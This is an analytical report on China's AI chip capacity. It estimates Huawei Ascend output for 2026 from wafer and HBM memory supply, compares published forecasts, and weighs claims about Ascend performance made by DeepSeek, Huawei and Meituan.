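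The same month, a Chinese start-up called Landau Flint exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. Its staff expected series production to be another three to five years away, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). One of the company's smaller sources is rated at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Even a finished light source would be only one part of a lithography machine.

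Forecasts of how long a country will take to develop a technology can be mistaken for estimates of how far behind it is. In September 2026 Frank Rohmund, who runs the semiconductor business at ASML's optics supplier Zeiss, called it a "reasonable assumption" that China would need 15 years to develop EUV machines. In *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, Kyriasoglou and Engle treated this as meaning that China was 15 years behind. But a country that is 15 years behind may catch up in less time by copying what already works, or take longer if it can't buy the parts.

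Analysts at the bank UBS likened China's EUV technology to ASML's in 2004, based partly on patents for light sources and lasers, according to Infobae's *Un experto aseguró que China está 15 años atrasada en la tecnología* (2026). At ASML's pace, commercial chips would follow around 2041. Patents are an imperfect measure of a secret project, because its engineers may not publish their best work. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) also start from ASML's history in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and suggest the late 2030s as a baseline for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines.

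ASML and Zeiss want investors to believe that no Chinese rival is close, and governments to believe that export controls will create one. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, made both points on an earnings call, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*. But both companies know better than almost anyone how hard lithography machines are to build, and their timelines are broadly in line with those of outside analysts.

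"Production" can also mean only a few machines. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines, an older type that SMIC still has to import in quantity, and is moving towards "limited commercial deployment". James puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

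## Estimating output from the supply of wafers and memory

Epoch AI calculated half of its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 from how many Huawei could assemble with the memory it could get. This kind of estimate doesn't require an informant inside the company, because Huawei can't finish more chips than its scarcest part allows. If it has compute dies for a million chips but memory for only 300,000, it can finish at most 300,000, even if it makes more dies.

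### From wafers to chips

The method needs two formulas:

*working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield*

*finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

Huawei's Ascend 910C shows how these estimates work. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies, allowing for waste at the round edge. Patel and colleagues described a case in which SMIC used at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies. That many wafers would hold 19.2 million dies a year. If 18% work, Huawei gets about 3.5 million dies. Each 910C needs two, so that is enough for 1.4 million finished chips at an 80% packaging yield.

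Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C needs eight, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips, or 200,000 after packaging losses. On these numbers, doubling SMIC's wafer output would add no chips, which is why they considered memory the limit on Huawei's production.

Beijing's behaviour in trade talks offers some support for this view. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on TSMC or lithography machines.

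Some of the wafer figures in the same study are less reliable. It states that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, including defective ones. The figure is presumably for a year. The study also estimates that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, which would take about 12.5 million working dies. Even if SMIC made them on all 60,000 advanced wafers a month that the study forecasts for that year, 22% of the dies would have to work. Memory could easily be the limit even if Huawei also lacked the silicon for 5 million chips.

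### Why large dies fail more often

The yield in the first formula depends heavily on the size of the die. Suppose flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. Divide a die of area *A* into *n* tiny patches. Each patch has a chance of about *DA/n* of containing a flaw, so the chance that all of them are clean is *(1 − DA/n)ⁿ*. As the patches get smaller, this approaches

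*yield = exp(−D × A)*

where *exp* means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Epoch AI's phone die, with its 70% yield, implies 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die would then have 2.1 flaws on average, which is why only 12% of such dies would work. The same rule gives the 18% used above for the 910C's dies.

Splitting an 800-square-millimetre die into two halves raises output because engineers can test the halves before packaging, discard the bad ones and pair up the good ones. Each half has a 35% chance of working, so without testing, both halves of a pair would work only 12% of the time (35% of 35%), the same as the large die. With testing, silicon that would have made 100 large dies, 12 of them good, makes 35 good pairs. However, Huawei has to connect more dies in each package, which gives the package more ways to fail.

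The rule is too strict for AI chips, because they are mostly identical cores and a designer can switch off a faulty one. If these cores cover 80% of a 665-square-millimetre die and Huawei can sell a die with one flaw in the cores, the yield rises from 18% to 42%. If it can tolerate two flaws, the yield is 59%. Flaws also tend to cluster on real wafers, which leaves more dies flawless than the formula predicts. But a flawless die may still run too slowly to sell.

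Published yields for Ascend are much lower than 42%. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, cites reports of 5% and 20%. Even at 5%, 20,000 wafers a month would provide dies for about 380,000 finished 910Cs a year, more than CXMT's memory could support. Domestic memory is therefore scarcer than domestic silicon at every reported yield, if SMIC sets aside that many wafers.

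SMIC may not have the wafers to spare. Tom's Hardware reports that it wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000 a month for all customers, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025.

### What was left of the stockpile

Huawei also had foreign memory. Patel and colleagues put the Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. About 7 million of those arrived in December 2024, after the US announced its controls but before companies had to comply.

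Epoch AI estimated how many of these memory stacks Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked, so Huawei had to start five packages for every four chips it finished.

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stockpile held by all Chinese firms | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used to make 300,000 910Bs, at four each | −1.5 million |
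| Used to make 610,000 910Cs, at eight each | −6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks could go into 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei had enough memory left for only 150,000 910Cs if it received 70% of the stockpile, but enough for 410,000 if it received 90%. A packaging yield of 70% would also reduce the estimate to 150,000, because Huawei would have already wasted more memory and would continue to waste more.

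The calculation is still precise enough to test the claim, attributed to White House officials in December 2025, that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Allowing for packaging losses, two million would need 20 million memory stacks, about seven times what Epoch AI thinks was left. No plausible change to the assumptions closes that gap. The claim could be right only if it refers to the capacity of the factories that make compute dies.

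### Epoch AI's total for 2026

Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output into four groups according to where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably a slower type, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

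The 910C figure is higher than 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Huawei can't use all its memory interchangeably, because the old Samsung stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, while the smaller version of the 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks of a faster type.

Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese-made HBM starts from SemiAnalysis' forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will use for it. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, out of a total of 265,000, and about 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It also estimates that 35% of the memory dies CXMT makes for HBM3 are functional and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, so about a quarter of the dies end up in usable stacks.

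The estimate depends as much on timing as on yield. The figure of 30,000 wafers a month is a year-end rate, and Epoch AI assumes a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity grew steadily, that period would supply roughly 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the year-end rate.

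A rough calculation gives a result close to Epoch AI's 240,000. If each wafer holds 500 memory dies, the yield is 25%, and each stack uses eight dies, then 100,000 wafers make about 1.5 million stacks. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 75% of these, plus all the output of XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That comes to 1.3 million stacks, enough for about 260,000 working 950DTs. The match is partly luck, since 500 dies per wafer is a round guess.

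An analyst who ignored the delay and applied the year-end rate to the whole year would estimate nearly a million 950DTs from the same forecast of CXMT's wafers. Epoch AI notes that its two timing adjustments cut the estimate for domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on this arithmetic. In September 2026 three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market (*China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, carried by The Standard). Two of them said that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% in two months. We would expect such increases if memory were the limit. But the price of the 950PR also rose by about 30% during the year. If that chip contains no HBM, high demand or the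 general rise in memory prices must explain part of the increase.

Customers' plans also suggest a shortage. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Those 1.5 million Ascends equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, while the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce equal 23 million. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Huawei's total is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

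### Other forecasts for the same year

Forecasts for 2026 range from about 250,000 chips to more than two million. Forecasters counted different things, which explains much of the spread.

| Source | Figure for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 600,000 | 910Cs in Huawei's plan, some with dies from stock |
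| IFP, October 2025 | 275,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could support |
| CFR, median case, December 2025 | 1 million | Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s |
| CFR, high case, December 2025 | 2 million | The same mix |
| DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) | 2.123 million | Shipments of high-end cloud AI chips by all Chinese companies |
| AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* | about 600,000 | Chips that all Chinese-made HBM could support |
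| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei chips with memory from every source |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 240,000 | Only the 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM |

All three estimates between 240,000 and 300,000 use SemiAnalysis' forecasts for CXMT, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT, all three are wrong in the same direction. The estimates are also for different chips. A 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C, so Epoch AI reaches a similar number of chips with considerably less memory.

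AI Frontiers, an online publication, made a much higher estimate of Chinese memory production. It expected about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield. That arithmetic works only if the 7 million are complete stacks. If they were single memory dies, eight to a stack, they would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips. Counted as stacks, the estimate is more than three times SemiAnalysis' forecast, a sign of how little outsiders know about CXMT's output.

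CFR's figures are scenarios, not estimates derived from supplies of wafers or memory. Chris McGuire, who wrote the CFR analysis, opposed selling the H200 to China and wanted to show that Huawei would remain far behind even on generous assumptions. In the high case, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, but its computing power is only 2% of Nvidia's, down from 4% in 2026. In the median case, the share falls from under 3% to 1%. This is a good way to argue, because if the assumptions are too generous, Huawei is even further behind. But the high case is less generous than CFR suggests. It starts from 800,000 chips in 2025, which CFR calls double the highest public estimates. Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier, though theirs included some of the weaker 910Bs.

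DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market. If that means half of Chinese companies' shipments, Huawei would ship at least 1.06 million chips, which is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. DIGITIMES also gives Chinese companies about 13% of the global market. This appears to be a share of units, and most Chinese chips are far weaker than Nvidia's, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 4% of Nvidia's computing power. DIGITIMES's growth rate of 136% implies about 900,000 Chinese chips in 2025. IDC counted 812,000 from Huawei alone, and adding the roughly 110,000 that Cambricon sold already exceeds that total, so DIGITIMES and IDC must define the market differently.

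Besides its estimate from Chinese memory, IFP gives a range for Huawei's total output of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, which Feith later quoted to the Senate. The two ends of the range come from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg. Epoch AI's later estimate is well above that range, at about 232,000 B300-equivalents using IFP's conversion rate. IFP had also warned that such projections mostly rested on models of factory capacity. In October 2025, every published teardown of an Ascend had found foreign dies, so outsiders had no direct evidence that China was making the chips itself in large numbers.

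### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows the effect of changing Epoch AI's assumptions one at a time, while keeping its estimate of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. The last row combines the three changes that favour Huawei, counting Huawei's share of the stockpile as 90%.

| Change | Huawei's chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
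| Huawei makes 500,000 950PRs, not 750,000 | 1.25 million | 750,000 | 3.3% |
| Huawei received 70% of the HBM stockpile | 1.37 million | 780,000 | 3.4% |
| No smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 1.27 million | 720,000 | 3.1% |
| Five times as much smuggled HBM in 2026 | 1.82 million | 1.04 million | 4.5% |
| Four times as much Chinese-made HBM | 2.22 million | 1.24 million | 5.4% |
| All the favourable changes at once | 2.67 million | 1.51 million | 6.6% |

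Ordinary mistakes about CXMT or smuggling could change the estimated number of chips by hundreds of thousands, so the difference between 1.3 million and 1.7 million is not very meaningful. Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's varies by a similar proportion, but even in the row most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia produces about 15 times as much. To reach half of Nvidia's total, Huawei would need about 23 million 950s. Equipping them all with HBM would take about 114 million stacks, almost nine times the entire stockpile that Chinese firms built up in 2024.

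The supply of compute dies probably doesn't change this estimate. At the yields given by the simple rule, 1.5 million Ascends need about 11,000 wafers a month, and fewer if Huawei still has TSMC dies for its 910Cs. SMIC could make that many even if its capacity is at the low end of the estimates, though it would have to make fewer phone chips. The true total would be lower if yields on the new N+3 process are very poor or packaging plants can't keep up, and Epoch AI describes its memory-based figures for domestic production as upper bounds in that case.

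The choice of number format affects the estimate more than most of these inputs do. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China, assuming Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran in 8-bit format. The ratio rose to 49 if they ran in 4-bit format, where they are much faster. IFP thought the 8-bit figure was closer to how AI companies then used the chips. It opposed the sales, as CFR did, but published both figures.

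### How the gap could narrow

A forecast for one year doesn't show how quickly China could catch up. Epoch AI modelled Huawei's output through 2028 on the assumption that it had only Chinese-made HBM, and split the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

*gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte*

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200 times. Wang and colleagues expect the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, because CXMT would then be using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM. But Nvidia's newer chips would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei would produce around a million H100-equivalents that year. Extra memory would help it less than in 2026, because its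 chips would be further behind Nvidia's.

CXMT could grow faster than this. It already has the wafers, and Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. The obstacles are equipment, yield and money. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary memory earns CXMT higher margins than HBM and delivers more than three times as many bits per wafer. The company's prospectus set out plans for 29.5 billion yuan without mentioning HBM. Beijing may override these commercial preferences, and Wang and colleagues already assume it will to some extent.

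Huawei would also have to share the extra memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, which needs both HBM and space on SMIC's production lines, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

Huawei could also get around the shortage by using slower memory instead of HBM. If it made 750,000 more 950PRs with slower memory, its 2026 total would rise to about 1.26 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5% of Nvidia's, and SMIC would need only about 3,000 more wafers a month. ByteDance and Alibaba have ordered the 950PR, so Patel and colleagues' view that slower memory is unsuitable for leading AI models now looks too pessimistic. The chip suits the stage at which a model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. It is much less suitable for generating the answer, so Huawei can't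 replace all its HBM this way. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include another chip with such slow memory.

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a similar route on the logic side, in which SMIC doubles its wafer output and Huawei combines smaller dies with advanced packaging. That route would mostly produce spare dies while HBM remains the scarcest part, but it would matter a great deal if Huawei moved away from HBM.

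Huawei also compares better with Nvidia when analysts measure output by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's by bandwidth and about 1% by arithmetic speed. By the same conversion, all 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. Bandwidth may be the more relevant measure for a company that mainly runs finished models. Assuming a price of $20,000, Epoch AI found that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. At the price Reuters reported in September, the 950DT offers only a little over half as much.

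Huawei would have to smuggle an extraordinary amount of memory to change the result. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories. Its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and about $450 billion at the price a Shenzhen broker quoted for HBM3E.

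In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese manufacturing, China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly a seventh of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher than those for earlier years because it depends on the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, which Huawei hasn't published.

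## Testing claims about performance

The estimate that Huawei's 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s is based on published peak speeds, which the chips may not reach in real work. A published specification is the weakest evidence of performance. A maker's own benchmark is somewhat better, a customer's report is better than that, and a test that outsiders can repeat is better still. The strongest evidence is a large job completed on the chips, as long as outsiders can tell which chips did the work.

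### From specification to finished job

Even a chip's published specifications can conflict. In 2025 TrendForce relayed reports that the Ascend 910C reaches 320 TFLOPS in 16-bit format, while *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives 752. The lower figure probably comes from confusing the 910C with the older 910B, since the same TrendForce article puts the 910C at 60–70% of an H100's performance and 320 TFLOPS would be only 32%.

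Huawei leaves out some of the most important specifications for its largest systems. It advertises bandwidth of 1 terabyte a second per chip for its planned SuperPoD, which connects 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that this figure is how much data each chip can send into the shared network. Huawei doesn't publish measurements of how much reaches the receiving chip.

Makers run a model in their benchmarks, but they choose the conditions. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) reports that each 910C generated 2,400 tokens a second while individual users received a token about every 50 milliseconds, which works out to roughly 120 users per chip. This is a peak result, so throughput would probably be lower on an ordinary day. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow also reported that CloudMatrix beat Nvidia's H800 and H100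 at running DeepSeek's R1 model.

Customers know more about ordinary use, and how they divide up scarce chips can be more informative than what they say about the chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference (running finished models) and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

Outside tests of training usually report utilization:

*utilization = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip)*

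Two utilization figures are comparable only if the testers counted operations in the same way. A common shortcut leaves out the core of "attention", the step in which a model compares each token with others. That core made up only about 2% of the operations in a training run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but 26.5% for the smallest Ascend model in *ForgeTrain* (2026). For that Ascend model, the shortcut would make a true utilization of 30% appear to be 22%.

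*ForgeTrain* counts every operation the same way on Ascend and Nvidia chips. This is a good method for outsiders to copy, but its Ascend models have only 130 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Tests that small can't show how well thousands of Ascend chips work together.

### One CloudMatrix against one Nvidia rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is faster than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the system White House officials compared it with in December 2025. The speeds in the table come from the April 2025 comparison by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, and the power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

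| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix ÷ NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Total peak speed, 16-bit | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Peak speed per chip | 781 TFLOPS | 2,500 TFLOPS | 0.31 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Peak speed per kilowatt | 0.54 PFLOPS | 1.24 PFLOPS | 0.43 |

"As good as Nvidia" is therefore true, and even an understatement, if it refers to the total speed of one system. CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's system and 2.1 times as much memory bandwidth. But each of its chips is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, and the system uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. Connecting 384 of Nvidia's chips would provide 960 PFLOPS, more than three times CloudMatrix's total.

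Patel and colleagues argue that the extra electricity hardly matters in China, which has plenty of power but is short of chips. That is a good defence of the design, but the chip shortage also limits how many systems Huawei can build. Each CloudMatrix uses 768 compute dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM. Even on generous assumptions, CFR expected Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, plus about 600 SuperPoDs, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

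The speeds are also theoretical peaks. Each chip in a CloudMatrix can exchange data with the others at 0.4 terabytes a second, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's rack, so the CloudMatrix may lose some of its advantage in total speed on jobs that need a lot of communication between chips.

It isn't clear how many of these figures come from Huawei. In July, SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed the 300 PFLOPS and 559 kilowatts to the company, but both match SemiAnalysis' comparison from three months earlier. Huawei officials declined to give further details when the company showed the system in Shanghai that month, according to TechSpot's *Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 could outpace Nvidia in the AI race, study suggests*. SemiAnalysis credits Huawei as one source for its chart, so some of the underlying specifications are probably the company's own. The SiliconANGLE and SemiAnalysis figures therefore can't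 be assumed to be independent.

### Where the 60% figure came from

Another widely repeated claim, attributed to researchers at DeepSeek, is that a 910C performs at 60% of an H100. Qi, writing in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, traced it to an article on AGIHunt, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The article said the 910C could reach "up to" 60% in what Qi translated as "reasoning tasks". The Chinese word for inference, 推理, also means reasoning, so the claim was almost certainly about inference.

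The claim spread in English through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. This article doesn't say which model DeepSeek ran, how many requests the chips handled at once or how anyone measured the result. It says the 910C is not the best choice for training, and quotes "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" on the poor reliability of Chinese chips in long training runs. TrendForce also describes Jin as being from DeepSeek. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* lists Jin among "AI industry figures" and mentions no connection to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's staff may still have run the test, but the public evidence for it is a second-hand account on social media.

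The 60% figure is plausible. On paper, the 910C has 76% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 97% of its memory bandwidth, and Huawei's less mature software could easily lower its real performance to 60% of the H100's.

Blablová and Rahman then applied the 60% figure to the H100's theoretical peak and concluded that the 910C had reached about 593 TFLOPS, or 80% of its own peak. But their note also cites tests in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 TFLOPS. Taking 60% of that gives 420 to 450 TFLOPS, less than 60% of the 910C's peak. Neither calculation is reliable, because the 60% figure is for inference, which often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

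CFR cited the 60% figure, an inference result, as evidence about training. Huawei's chips probably do worse at training, so this mistake weakened CFR's case that Huawei was far behind. Later in the same analysis, CFR made a smaller error by writing that the H100 was "60 percent better" than the 910C. If the 910C performs at 60% of an H100, the H100 is 67% better. By 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting the 60% figure as an established result of DeepSeek's testing.

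### DeepSeek's four-to-one ratio

A better-documented comparison comes from a leaked transcript that circulated online, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours at a private meeting in July 2026. Cunningham reports that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round, and Liang was reportedly frustrated that the discussions had become public. This suggests that the leak was real, though it doesn't confirm every number in the transcript. Liang also had a reason to make DeepSeek's chip supply sound adequate, because the company wanted the investors' money.

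Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. The specifications roughly support this four-to-one ratio. Nvidia's B200 is three times as fast as Huawei's 910C in 16-bit format (2,250 TFLOPS against 752) and 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 8-bit format (4,500 against 1,000).

Cunningham also compared the chips in use. He estimated that 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's latest model, could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark called InferenceX, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s processed about 79 billion a day. Per chip, that is about 1.1 billion tokens for Nvidia and 190 to 300 million for Huawei, so one Nvidia chip processed as much as roughly four to six Ascends. The benchmark favoured Nvidia because it used faster settings, shorter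 prompts and software written for Nvidia's chips. A separate calculation gave a ratio of about three for the newer 950DT. Cunningham settled on a ratio of three to five for inference, which makes Liang's ratio reasonable.

The main weakness of this analysis is that only the Nvidia figures were measured. The Ascend figures come from a model, and Cunningham published its results before the full method. The same caution applies to his finding that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. If he is right, CloudMatrix's poor efficiency may not carry over to Huawei's newer systems, at least for inference.

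Cunningham estimates that Nvidia has an eight- to tenfold advantage in training. Training takes more arithmetic, and the chips must constantly exchange updates, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in about five.

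That comparison assumes that Nvidia's customers use their chips very efficiently. Kimi K3 would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so finishing in five days requires about 1,100 TFLOPS of useful work from each GB300. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Nvidia's similar B300 reached 21% of its 2,250 TFLOPS peak, or 18% when the average includes warm-up after restarts. At 18%, each chip would do about 405 TFLOPS of useful work, the job would take 14 days, and Nvidia's advantage would be between three and four to one. One run may not be typical, and a ratio of eight to ten is plausible for a well-run Nvidia cluster, but it is less certain than the comparison suggests.

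The difference between training and inference matters for another of Liang's reported claims. According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, Liang said that training a model on the scale of today's largest would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, again a ratio of four to one. At Cunningham's ratio, the same training would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends, more than a third of the 950s Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

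### What DeepSeek used Ascends for

In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 it released V4, which it said it had optimized for Ascend. The two reports may be about different kinds of work, so they don't necessarily show a turnaround.

In pre-training, a model first learns from trillions of tokens of text. This is usually the largest continuous computing job. Developers then improve the model in post-training, for example by showing it selected answers or by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. Finally, in inference, the finished model answers users.

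The evidence that DeepSeek uses Ascends is strongest for inference. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's prices as Huawei scaled up production of the 950, which makes sense only if DeepSeek planned to run the model on those chips. The fleet of 16,000 could probably meet demand for DeepSeek's paid services. Cunningham estimates that demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and the fleet's capacity at 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran V4-Flash, the lighter version of the model.

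Post-training on Ascends is also plausible, since much of it is generating answers, as in inference. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4-Flash on 910Cs, including a run to check that the training system was stable. A Tom's Hardware headline made the project sound bigger by mentioning DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models. The paper includes measurements from a V4-Pro training workload, but the team tested the full post-training process on V4-Flash. The article's claim that the team used at least 1,000 910Cs came from the Shenzhen city government. Huawei took part in the work, so this is closer to a maker's benchmark than to an outside test.

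There is no good public evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of the model's training, and that Huawei didn't specify the stage in its statement. DeepSeek could have failed to train R2 on Ascends in 2025, pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and still relied heavily on Huawei for everything afterwards.

### Meituan's 50,000 chips

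The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in June 2026. Meituan said the model was the first with over a trillion parameters to complete both training and inference on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. The claim to be first depends on the model's size, because the Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained a smaller model entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024.

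The 1.6 trillion parameters make the job sound larger than it was, because LongCat-2.0 uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two are for processing the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the model, gives the amount of training text as more than 35 trillion tokens:

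*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations*

If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been 33 times higher.

Cunningham assumes that the chips achieved 30% utilization, as Huawei reported for one of its own training runs on about 6,000 Ascends, and that the cluster made progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time because of failures, restarts and delays. At that utilization, a 910B with a peak of 320 TFLOPS would do 96 TFLOPS of useful work, or about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in a full day of running. The table shows how long the job would take.

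| Share of time spent making progress | Chip-days | Days on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 million | 24 |
| 75% | 1.6 million | 32 |
| 60% | 2.0 million | 41 |
| 40% | 3.0 million | 61 |

Cunningham's central estimate is 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days. Meituan's page mentions "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests at least two million and so one of the slower rows. According to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a second-hand summary of Meituan's account, training took more than a month. The claim is therefore feasible with ordinary assumptions, but this agreement can't prove the run happened as described.

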